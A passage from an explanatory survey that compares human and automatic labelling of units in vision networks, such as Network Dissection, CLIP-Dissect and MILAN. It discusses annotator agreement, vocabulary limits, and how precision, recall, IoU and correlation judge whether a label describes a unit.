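The researchers then chose images that fitted the words well. They searched for the 47 words and related terms, which produced about 100,000 images, and removed the unsuitable ones. For each word, they had three annotators vote on the candidates, shortlisted about 200 images with many votes, and checked these by hand to select 120. Textures that people found hard to name were therefore unlikely to be included, so high agreement on these images would be weak evidence that people agree about the patterns that happen to activate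 a unit.

The researchers collected five judgements per label to find out which other words applied to each picture. They combined these with a statistical model that also estimated each annotator's reliability. The model gave most labels a probability near 0% or 100%, so the combined answers had little uncertainty, but the five people could still have disagreed a fair amount. About 0.5% of the annotators seemed to answer at random.

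*Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) collected free descriptions instead of relying on the fixed vocabulary. Five people described each picture from the dataset in their own words, using at least five words each. They produced 22,435 phrases for 5,369 images, but only 655 phrases were frequent enough for the researchers to use in their evaluation. Some of this variety came from the instructions, which invited people to mention colour, shape, pattern, style and material as well as texture. The annotators also saw the official texture word for each picture, which gave them a reason to add something else. Still, five people can easily give different and accurate descriptions of the same "striped" picture, so choosing one as *the* human label would be somewhat arbitrary.

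Materials cause a different problem, because workers confuse similar ones. Broden's material labels come from OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs in which paid workers outlined surfaces and named them. According to *Understanding OpenSurfaces*, a summary by juandejoya (2017), workers picked each material from a fixed list of 34. When members of the same team later reused the data for *Material Recognition in the Wild with the Materials in Context Database* (Bell, Upchurch and colleagues, 2014), they found that many workers could not tell stone from concrete, granite from marble, or clear plastic from opaque plastic. They merged each pair because many of the labels would otherwise have been wrong.

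Broden uses the original OpenSurfaces release and has 32 materials, whereas Bell and colleagues ended up with 23 categories, so at least some of the confusing distinctions may remain in Broden. If a unit responds to polished countertops and gets the label "marble", an annotator might reject the label because the patches look like granite, or accept it without being able to tell the two apart. Neither answer is much evidence of whether the unit responds to a consistent kind of surface.

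A program assigned Broden's colour labels, so they offer no comparable record of disagreement. Two people using its eleven colour names would have fewer ways to differ than with 47 textures or 584 objects. Most people would accept "blue" for a set of blue patches, but the short list could also make some units hard to label. It has no good name, for example, for a unit that responds to a narrow range of greenish blue.

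These datasets don't settle whether people agree more about objects than about textures, because their tasks differed. ADE20K let people name things freely and measured how many pixels had matching labels, the texture researchers asked yes-or-no questions about chosen pictures, and the OpenSurfaces workers selected from a list. A fair comparison would give the same people the same task for both kinds of concept. The evidence does suggest that familiar objects have more predictable names, but that is a narrower claim than saying people recognise them more readily.

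### Sharing a word and seeing the same pattern

Young children can recognise that two things belong together before they can name them. Rosch and colleagues showed children three pictures at a time, such as two cats and a car, and asked which two were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds chose correctly 99% of the time, while guessing would have been right a third of the time. They correctly named only 65% of the pairs.

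In a harder version of the task, children had to match two different kinds of animal or two different kinds of vehicle. They sorted the animals and the vehicles about equally well, but from age four to the fifth grade they were better at naming the animal pairs. Their knowledge of the words differed between the two categories even though their ability to see the grouping was similar.

Adults seem to have a similar problem with surfaces. Kavita Bala, one of the creators of OpenSurfaces, said in *Crowdsourcing creates a database of surfaces* (2013) that people recognise materials very well but are "very bad at communicating the information". The labels alone don't show whether the workers who mixed up granite and marble could match two samples of the same stone but didn't know what to call it, or couldn't see the difference in a photograph.

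The same ambiguity affects the labels of units. Suppose a low-layer unit responds to fine diagonal lines. Three people may all notice the lines but describe them as "stripes", "fabric" and "slanted pattern". The researchers will use the phrase whose writer was most confident. If that phrase is "fabric", the unit may fail the validation vote even though all three people noticed the pattern.

People can also agree on a word while responding to different features. Two annotators might both accept "tree" for a set of patches, one because of the leafy texture and the other because of the branching shape. We could not tell from their agreement which of these activates the unit. This may be especially common with object labels, because one common noun covers a familiar object's colour, texture and parts.

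The three-picture task could also separate the effects of vocabulary and recognition for units. An annotator would see two patches that strongly activate one unit and a third that activates another, and choose the odd one out without naming anything. If people did this equally well for conv1 and conv5 but named the conv1 units less consistently, the difference would come from their vocabulary. If they also chose less accurately for conv1, the patterns themselves would be harder to recognise, as Bau and colleagues suggested.

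## Why do a person and an automatic method give the same unit different labels?

In conv4 of the scene-trained AlexNet, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", which Network Dissection labelled "chequered". Zhou and colleagues include both units among their examples and comment that the automatic labels match the human ones well but sometimes describe a concept differently.

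For the first unit, "crosswalk" is close to a special case of "horizontal lines". A crosswalk is a row of painted bars, so a unit that responds to horizontal lines will often respond to crosswalks, as well as to blinds, stairs and shelves. Both labels can fit the same top images, but testing the unit on images of blinds would show whether "crosswalk" is too narrow or "horizontal lines" is too broad.

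Neither "windows" nor "chequered" implies the other, but both labels fit the front of an office block, where rows of windows form a grid. Showing the network a chessboard, which has no windows, and a single round window, which isn't chequered, would help to decide between them. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, so we can't call either label wrong.

Network Dissection also scored the two words on different photographs, because it counts only images that have labels of the relevant category. The score for "chequered" comes from the texture collection, and the score for "window" comes from photographs with labelled objects or parts. The unit may pick out checked patterns in the first set and windows in the second, in which case its label is the word with the higher IoU.

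### Words that the list lacks

Network Dissection could not have produced "horizontal lines", because Broden has "lined", "striped" and "banded" but no word for the direction of the lines. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives a clearer example of a missing concept. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, it found a unit whose best description in Broden's terms was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

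This three-part description comes from letting the program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the program uses a beam search. It starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, joins each of these to further concepts, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. With up to ten concepts per formula, the average IoU of the layer's 512 units rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this rise is to be expected, since a wider choice of formulas should give a best score at least as high as before. The search can also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, so an odd label may come from the search rather than the unit.

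Even a long formula contains only concepts from the list, so Mu and Andreas had to look at the images themselves to see the rails. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the list. Their method, MILAN, learns to write phrases from human examples. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the top 15 images with the active regions highlighted, and each wrote a sentence summarising what the regions showed. The researchers then trained a captioning model on these 60,000 descriptions so that it could describe units in other networks. It labelled one unit "splashes of water", and Broden has no clear equivalent for "splashes".

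*CLIP-Dissect* still chooses labels from a list, but the list is easy to extend. It uses CLIP, a pair of image and text networks trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any picture, without anyone outlining objects. The program computes these scores for 20,000 English words, finds the 100 images with the highest average activation for a unit, and picks the word that fits those images best relative to how well it fits other units' images.

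### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Network Dissection labelled another unit in ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allowed a formula of ten concepts, it included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17. The unit responds to most kinds of sports field. A person would probably have written "sports fields", but Network Dissection could assign only one concept.

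IoU can also favour a narrow label over a broader one. Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, of which 100 show bullrings and 400 show other sports fields. If bullrings cover 300 pixels in the dataset, the IoU for "bullring" is 100/(500 + 300 − 100), or 0.14. If sports fields of all kinds cover 10,000 pixels, the IoU for "sports field" is 500/10,000, or 0.05. "Bullring" scores higher even though every active pixel lies on a sports field. The scores of Broden's colours are limited in the same way.

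MILAN and CLIP-Dissect control how specific a label is in another way. Both use versions of this score for a description $d$ of a unit's top images $E$:

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

MILAN scores a description $d$ by taking the log probability that a person would use it for a unit's images and subtracting $\lambda$ times the log probability that a person would use it for any unit. Suppose people would write "object" for this unit 30% of the time and for units in general 20% of the time, and would write "lamp" 20% and 0.5% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0, "object" scores higher. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the value used in MILAN, "lamp" scores higher because people rarely use it for other units. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects how specific the labels are.

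MILAN still makes errors by writing labels that are too specific or too general. It wrote "dog noses" where a person had written "noses", and "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to mark concepts in the images at several levels of detail, and its search can select the level that best matches each unit. The user can then add or remove concepts and run the search again.

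### Concepts that appear together

CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer unit in ResNet-152 "zebra", although the unit's receptive field is far too small to contain a zebra and it probably just detects stripes. It labelled another unit "underwater" when a more accurate label was probably "blue". According to *CLIP-Dissect*, human annotators made the same mistake about the second unit, so a person and a program can agree on a label and both be wrong.

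A large vocabulary makes this kind of error more likely because it contains more words for things that merely accompany the pattern. CLIP-Dissect labelled several units in an early layer of ResNet-50 "snorkeling", while MILAN described them as blue or green objects. Broden's eleven colour names would have been less precise but more accurate.

We need pictures in which a pattern and its usual surroundings occur separately to tell the two apart. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) generate such pictures in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, first adds close-up crops of the active regions to the collection of images. A captioning model describes the unit's top images, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the researchers run these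 through the original network. Each candidate's final score combines how strongly its pictures activate the unit with how much they resemble the unit's top images.

An automatic method can choose among five candidate labels for a unit by generating pictures of each and measuring how strongly they activate the unit. If a unit detects stripes, pictures of striped wallpaper should activate it about as well as pictures of zebras. But the method can choose "stripes" only if it is among the candidates, and some pairs of labels are hard to separate even then. Generated underwater scenes, for example, are mostly blue, so they would also activate a unit that detects blue. In a test on 200 units, choosing labels this way raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, compared with using the first candidate. It made no difference in the lowest of the four layers tested.

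*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests the related idea of giving a vision–language model contrasting examples along with the request for a label. In principle, an image of a striped shirt with no zebra could serve the same purpose as the generated wallpaper.

### Active regions and whole pictures

People may also describe a unit differently depending on how much of each picture they consider. Bai and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 unit whose close-up crops suggest "blue" and whose full pictures suggest an aquatic scene. Network Dissection compares regions, so it should favour "blue". CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map into one number per picture, which discards the location. Its label for another unit therefore failed to capture that the unit responds to white backgrounds.

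Annotators usually see highlighted regions, but they can also see the surroundings, which may influence their labels. MILAN can also describe the surroundings instead of the active region. For one unit, a person described the highlighted regions as "the crowd", while MILAN's label was "athletes", who were outside those regions.

An experiment in *CLIP-Dissect* shows how much the matching rule can affect a unit's label. The output layer of an image classifier has one unit per class, so the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 267 of the 365 output units have class names that appear in Broden. *CLIP-Dissect* labeled 58% of these 267 units correctly, and Network Dissection labeled 44% correctly. Both methods used the same images and concept list, so the vocabulary cannot explain the gap. The gap might be different for units in a convolutional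 layer, because an output unit gives one number for the whole picture, which suits a method that ignores location.

### Different pictures for the same unit

Network Dissection used Broden, a collection of pictures that did not exist when people described AlexNet's units in 2014. Those people therefore worked from a different collection, and a unit's top images depend on the collection.

The choice of pictures can have a large effect on an automatic method's labels. In another test, *CLIP-Dissect* labelled the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, choosing from the 1,000 correct class names. It was right for 95% of the units when it used ImageNet pictures, 71% with Broden and 46% with CIFAR-100, which has far fewer kinds of object. The network, vocabulary and matching rule were the same each time.

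CIFAR-100 has no pictures of birds, so the heron units responded most strongly to pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs. The program still correctly labelled two of these units as particular kinds of heron, because CLIP scores how well a word fits a picture even when the thing itself is absent. A person looking at the same top images would probably have written "dolphins", which would describe the images fairly but be the wrong label for the unit.

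Two methods can also select different top images from the same collection if one ranks them by a unit's peak activation and the other by its average. Suppose the unit's activation map has 169 values. In one picture, two of the values are 20 and the rest are 0, so the peak is 20 and the average is about 0.24. In another, every value is 2, so the peak and the average are both 2. The first picture ranks higher by peak and the second by average. Ranking by peak favours small, distinct details, while ranking by average favours patterns that fill the frame. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect use the average, while MILAN's annotators saw images selected by peak.

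### One label for several concepts

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. For 50 of the other 88 units, the concepts in the formula had related names. For 28, the names were unrelated but the concepts shared a visual pattern. For the remaining 10, the formula described a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that is not blue.

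For a polysemantic unit, a person and a program can each name a different part of what activates it. MILAN's label for one such unit included dog faces but missed the cupcakes that also activate it. A formula with OR can include both, but it cannot show whether they share a pattern. A list of unrelated things looks much like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", whose items do share one, so Mu and Andreas had to judge this by eye.

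Other methods describe what a unit responds to at different levels of activation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's activations into ranges and find a formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give each concept a weight. Their predicted activation for a picture is the sum of each weight times the probability that its concept is present. The weights come from the whole range of activations, not only the highest.

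Unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only its top images would label it "snow", which fits those images but leaves out the animals.

Sparse autoencoders replace mixed units with new features that are meant to be easier to name. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to turn each patch's activations into a list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, ideally active for only one concept.

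These features have no names at first, so they too must be labelled. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the human labels in ADE20K. On nearly every measure, the features matched the labelled concepts better than the results of simpler techniques such as clustering did. This shows that the features can recover known concepts, but as with Broden, a feature for something the dataset doesn't label would not count as a match.

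*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds the sparse features into a version of CLIP, so that the same feature can respond to both words and pictures. It ran 98,619 words through the network and named each feature after the words that activated it most. For most features, the top words agreed with the top images. The top images for the "dog" feature, for example, included photographs, logos and pictures of text. This method only works for a network that takes in text as well as images, so it could not have labelled the units in AlexNet.

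*DUNE* (2026) keeps the original units but splits each into subunits. Its examples come from both vision networks and a language model. In the language model, one unit responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and the method divided it into 24 subunits. If each subunit has a clearer theme, people and programs should agree on its label more often, but they have 24 labels to check instead of one.

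### How people rated the newer labels

To evaluate MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared generated labels with labels people had written, rather than asking people to rate them. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas no more than 0.03. A formula can therefore fit a unit's activations better than a single word does and still be much less like what a person would write.

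People also described the same unit differently. In the same four networks, the average score between two people's descriptions of a unit was only 0.17 to 0.27. For one unit, three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". One listed the things in the pictures, one named their common shape, and one picked a single kind of animal, so a program could hardly match all three.

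Bai and colleagues tried to use these descriptions as correct answers for 103 units whose annotators had agreed relatively well. They found that labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher on average than MILAN, CLIP-Dissect or their own method. They attributed this to noise in the annotations. The similarity measures must also have contributed, since a measure that gives a high score to a meaningless word cannot identify a good label.

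*CLIP-Dissect* avoided this problem by asking people directly. For each label, three annotators rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this table, conv1 is the first layer and layer4 is the highest layer that the study tested.

| Layer | Average rating, ResNet-18 | Average rating, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
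| layer3 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The first layer scored best in both networks. The highest layer came second, although in ResNet-50 it was almost level with layer1. The overall average was 3.57. The researchers also gave ten units in each layer a random word, and these labels averaged 2.61, which was higher than they had expected. The real labels therefore averaged only 0.96 points more than random ones, on a scale that spans four points.

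Bai and colleagues asked workers to compare labels from four methods for 800 units in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18. For each unit, three workers saw ten top images, rated the four labels from 1 to 5, and chose the best. In the paper's example, the labels for a single unit were "blinds", "grid", "red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns", so automatic methods can disagree with one another as much as with people.

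| Method | Average rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Average rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |

These figures leave out 813 of the 3,000 responses (27%), in which the worker chose a "best" label that they had not given their highest rating. This check catches only some careless answers. A worker who filled in the form at random would choose a label with their highest rating, or one tied for it, 36% of the time. If all the discarded responses came from such workers, random answers would make up about a fifth of the remaining responses. The real proportion may be lower, because careful workers can be inconsistent too. Random answers pull each method's share of the "best" choices towards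 25%, so they are unlikely to have created Describe-and-Dissect's lead.

The choice of images is a more serious concern. Describe-and-Dissect builds its labels from captions of images with high average activation, and the workers saw images chosen by the same rule. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest peak activation would probably have been fairer to MILAN. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested labels on images from the whole range of activations, linear explanations did best overall and Describe-and-Dissect did less well.

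Which layers get the best-rated labels also depends on the method. In the test on 200 ResNet-50 units, labels from Describe-and-Dissect had average ratings of 3.54 in layer1, 4.00 in layer2, 4.24 in layer3 and 4.13 in layer4. Labels from CLIP-Dissect, in contrast, were rated about as highly in layer1 as in layer4. Bai and colleagues note that Describe-and-Dissect turns pictures into text before it looks for a common theme, so it probably misses purely visual patterns in lower layers. A layer's low rating may therefore be due to the labelling method and not to the units.

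### What a larger vocabulary changes

*CLIP-Dissect* also tested how vocabulary size affects the labels for ResNet-50's output units, using the same ImageNet pictures throughout. The text similarity between the labels and the true class names, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 with just the 1,000 class names. A longer list helps when it adds the missing word, but a short list of the right words worked far better, partly because it contained fewer wrong ones.

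A larger vocabulary removes disagreements caused by a missing word. It only partly resolves those about level of detail, because it offers labels at more levels without showing which one fits. It can also make a method more likely to confuse concepts that appear together. It doesn't change which pictures a method uses or how the method treats the active region, and if the vocabulary contains only single words, a polysemantic unit still gets just one of them. For the conv4 unit in AlexNet, a larger vocabulary could include "horizontal lines", but to choose that label over "crosswalk", the program would also need pictures of blinds or shelves and a score that rewards the label for covering them.

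## Does a label that fits the top images describe the unit?

When annotators vote on a label, they see only the images that activate the unit most strongly. If they all agree that fifteen patches show lamps, the patches almost certainly do. But "lamp" may still be a poor description of the unit, which may be inactive on most other lamps or respond nearly as strongly to things that aren't lamps. The annotators can't tell, because they haven't seen those images.

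A unit's top images are a tiny fraction of the images it is tested on. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded how AlexNet's units responded to 721,536 photographs. A unit's top 60 images, the number that Zhou and colleagues showed each worker in 2014, would be about one in 12,000 of these.

### Precision, recall and correlation

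Suppose we call a unit active on every image where its activation exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of those images that show the concept. Recall is the share of all images showing the concept on which the unit is active. The false-alarm proportion is 1 minus the precision, or the share of images activating the unit that don't show the concept. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *rate*, which is the share of all images without the concept on which the unit is active. Lowering the threshold can raise recall but never reduce it, and it usually reduces precision.

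Correlation needs no threshold, so it also takes weak activations into account. For $n$ images it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations over all the images. It is 1 if the label predicts the activation perfectly and about 0 if the unit's average activation is the same with and without the concept.

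*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares such measures on an imaginary unit that is active only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same precision, because every image that activates the unit shows both. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same recall, because the unit activates for all of them. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet", the correct label, above the others.

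The paper by Oikarinen and colleagues swaps the first two column headings. It treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so it uses "recall" for what Gale and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues before them, call "precision". Both conventions are legitimate, but a reader who misses the switch will think each paper is criticising the opposite measure.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests, which they ran on units in vision and language models. In the first, they took a label that suited a unit and added the concept to random inputs until twice as many had it. This made the label too broad, so a useful score should fall, but precision fell for none of the units. In the second, they removed the concept from half of the inputs that had it, which made the label too narrow. Precision fell for 99% of the units, but recall fell for only 46%. Correlation and IoU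 passed both tests, each falling for more than 93% of units.

Bau and colleagues used the 2017 vote to check labels that Network Dissection had chosen by IoU, which penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. The vote measured something close to precision, so a label that was too broad could still pass. It added human judgement about whether a word was apt, but it was a weaker test than IoU of how much of the unit's behaviour a label covers.

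Researchers have a practical reason to stick with precision because people need to judge only the top images. The other measures require judging whether the concept appears in images across the whole collection, most of which won't show it.

### The butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, shows how far precision and recall can differ. Gale and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. To approximate the 2014 method without asking people, they measured a unit's precision as the largest share of its top 60 images that belonged to a single class. For this unit, 59 of the 60 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Anyone looking at those images would write "butterfly", and a second group of annotators would surely accept that label.

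The photographs included 1,241 monarch butterflies, however, and the other 1,182 were all below the threshold. Recall was therefore under 5%.

A lower threshold would include more butterflies. Gale and colleagues found the threshold that maximized informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. At that threshold, over 99% of the images that activated the unit were not monarch butterflies.

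Other kinds of butterfly can account for at most a small share of the false alarms. If the unit was active on half of the monarch butterflies at this threshold, it was also active on more than 61,000 other photographs, and ImageNet's five other butterfly classes contain at most 6,500 between them. The unit's recall is also probably higher than it would be on all the photographs, because Gale and colleagues kept only those that AlexNet had classified correctly, which excluded monarchs that the network failed to recognise.

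Precision isn't the only measure that can make a unit look more selective than it is. Morcos and colleagues had proposed comparing a unit's average activation on one class, $\mu_A$, with its average on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one in ten butterfly photographs and one in a thousand other photographs, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 on butterflies and 0.01 on other photographs, which gives a score of 0.98. Yet the unit is inactive on 90% of butterflies, and in a collection like this one, about 85% of the images that activate it would show something other than a butterfly.

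Gale and colleagues searched about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers for "grandmother cells", units that are more active on every member of a class than on any other image. None came close, although Bowers and colleagues had found such units in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words. Gale and colleagues also checked a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors, and again found low recall and many false alarms. They concluded that networks like these do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

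### Images made to activate a unit

Researchers can generate a unit's top images instead of searching a collection for them. Gale and colleagues used a method called activation maximization, in which a second network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The method runs the picture through AlexNet, adjusts the numbers to raise the unit's activation, and repeats this 200 times. Small extra terms in the calculation keep the pictures realistic and varied. The researchers made 100 pictures for each unit, then asked people whether the pictures in a panel had an object in common.

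The study used 3,299 panels. At least 80% of annotators saw a common object for 4.3% of units in conv5, 3.1% in fc6 and 59.3% in the output layer.

Every unit in the output layer has a correct label, so we can use that layer to estimate how often this test misses objects. People failed to reach the 80% mark for about 41% of these units. If they missed objects equally often in conv5, the true figure would be about 7% rather than 4.3%. That is still very low, although hidden units may respond to less familiar views of objects and be harder to judge.

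The instructions matter more, because they told annotators to look for objects and not colours, shapes or textures. If everyone agreed that a unit's pictures were striped, the unit still counted as having no common object. The 4.3% is therefore not comparable with the 76% of conv5 units whose human label passed the first vote before the 2017 experiment, because those labels could be of any kind.

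The 2014 annotations of AlexNet's fifth layer after pooling offer a closer comparison. Zhou and colleagues counted 115 of the 256 units in the scene-trained network as not detecting objects, leaving 141, or 55%, that did. But that network had learned to tell scenes apart, largely by the objects in them, and the copy trained on ImageNet had fewer object units. The 2014 labels also came from a worker looking at real photographs, whereas Gale and colleagues required 80% of annotators to agree about artificial images. These differences in method could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies about how many units respond to objects.

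The figures also don't rise steadily from lower to higher layers. Fc6 is above conv5 but did slightly worse. The large increase came only at the output layer, where training assigns each unit an object.

### What a detector has to do

Some of the disagreement is about what "detector" means. For Gale and colleagues, a butterfly detector should be active on most butterflies and on little else. Bau and colleagues thought it enough to show that their aeroplane unit responds much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other things. The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% is the average of its recall and the share of other images on which it stays below the threshold.

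The same unit can meet one of these standards and fail the other, because butterflies and aeroplanes are rare in ImageNet. Suppose the aeroplane unit was active on 85.6% of aeroplanes and 14.4% of everything else, which fits its balanced accuracy. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so 100,000 photographs spread evenly over the classes would include 200 aeroplanes. The unit would be active on 171 of those and on 14,371 other photographs. Nearly 99% of the images that activated it would therefore not show aeroplanes, which is about the same share of mismatches as for the butterfly unit.

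Monarch butterflies were one in 581 of the photographs that Gale and colleagues used. If exactly 99% of the images that activated the unit had shown something else, its false-alarm rate would have been about 17% of its recall. In a test with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, 85% of the images that activated it would then be butterflies. The actual proportion of false alarms was over 99%, so the unit would do somewhat worse in such a test, but it might still score fairly well.

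The proportion of a unit's active images that are false alarms depends on how common the concept is as well as on how selective the unit is. Butterflies are so rare here that even a unit with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would be active on about 1,117 butterfly photographs and 7,203 others, so 87% of its active images would be false alarms.

This is a fair reply to the claim that the butterfly unit has nothing to do with butterflies, but a weaker defence of the label. Someone who reads "butterfly detector" and sees that the unit is active will expect a butterfly, and at the best trade-off threshold they would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The unit's activity raises the probability of a butterfly only from about 0.2% to at most 1%.

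Recall is sometimes low because the label is too broad. In the scene-trained AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found six units for lamps, each responding to a particular type, and nine for people, which differed in the size or activity of the people they responded to. A unit that responds only to table lamps will miss every ceiling lamp. It may detect table lamps well, and the mistake is to label it "lamp". The annotators would have no way of noticing this mistake, because all of the unit's top images show lamps.

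Bau and colleagues saw something similar in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In a balanced test, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated picture would contain a large window. Yet some pictures had windows while the unit was inactive, so other units must have contributed to them.

Balanced accuracy barely penalises a label for being too narrow, so a high score supports the claim that a unit responds to aeroplanes, but not that it responds only to aeroplanes. Suppose the aeroplane unit also responded to every picture of some other object that makes up 0.2% of ImageNet. Its false-alarm rate would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points and its balanced accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, even though "aeroplane" would describe only half of what the unit responds to.

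### Testing a label on new examples

One way to estimate recall is to make new examples of the concept and see whether they activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this with pictures. It first sets aside units with scattered responses, which may have no well-defined function. These units still have top images, and people may find a theme in those images, as they can for an arbitrary mixture of units. For units with consistent responses, the method clusters the strongly activating images, has a vision–language model name each cluster, generates pictures from the names and measures how often they activate the unit.

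*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) ran a similar check on features that respond to text. It selected 1,347 features whose labels scored very well on an automated interpretability test, then generated new texts resembling the passages that activated each one. For 82 of the features (6%), at most half of the new texts activated the feature, and for 23 (2%), at most a fifth did. Spot checks suggested that the new texts were similar to the originals. Most features with convincing labels also passed this test, but looking only at the passages that activated a feature could not have revealed the failures.

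A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on the data. Oikarinen and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which units seemed to have a clear theme on one collection of text and a completely different one on another. They attribute this partly to looking only at the strongest activations.

Generated images have the opposite weakness to top images. If a unit responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", every generated black cat will activate it, and the label will look perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, using annotators' judgments of the top images to measure precision and generated images to measure recall. A label that is too broad would then fail on the generated images, and one that is too narrow would fail on the top images.

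### Correlation over all images

Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation between people's judgements of a label and the unit's activation across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. With three annotators per image, this would cost about $600 per label, so they needed to estimate the correlation from far fewer images.

A random sample doesn't work because most concepts are too rare. Each ImageNet class has only 50 of the 50,000 images, so a random sample of 90 has about a 91% chance of including none from a given class. The estimate would then contain no information about how the unit responds to that concept.

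The researchers used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then gives them less weight to compensate. The most informative images have a large product in the correlation formula, such as images that show the concept and strongly activate the unit. The researchers knew the activations but not yet which images showed the concept, so they used guesses from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. An image twenty times as likely to be picked as it would be at random gets a twentieth of the weight. This removes the bias towards strongly activating images, so the result is an estimate for the whole collection. In their tests, this method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

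The main study covered 200 randomly chosen units, 100 from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. For each label, two annotators viewed each of 90 images and ticked those that contained the concept, at a cost of 72 cents.

The labels came from five methods: CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, Linear Explanations (limited to one concept per unit), INVERT and MAIA. INVERT picks from the dataset's class names and their broader categories. MAIA is a language-model agent that can inspect a unit's top images and generate or edit pictures to test hypotheses about the unit. These five were the best single-concept methods in an automated comparison that also included Network Dissection and MILAN.

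The table gives the average correlations based on human answers alone, corrected for annotators' mistakes. The paper used SigLIP to help choose the images for these scores, but not to judge them. Its other set of scores, which combines human answers with SigLIP's outputs, is higher.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
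| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

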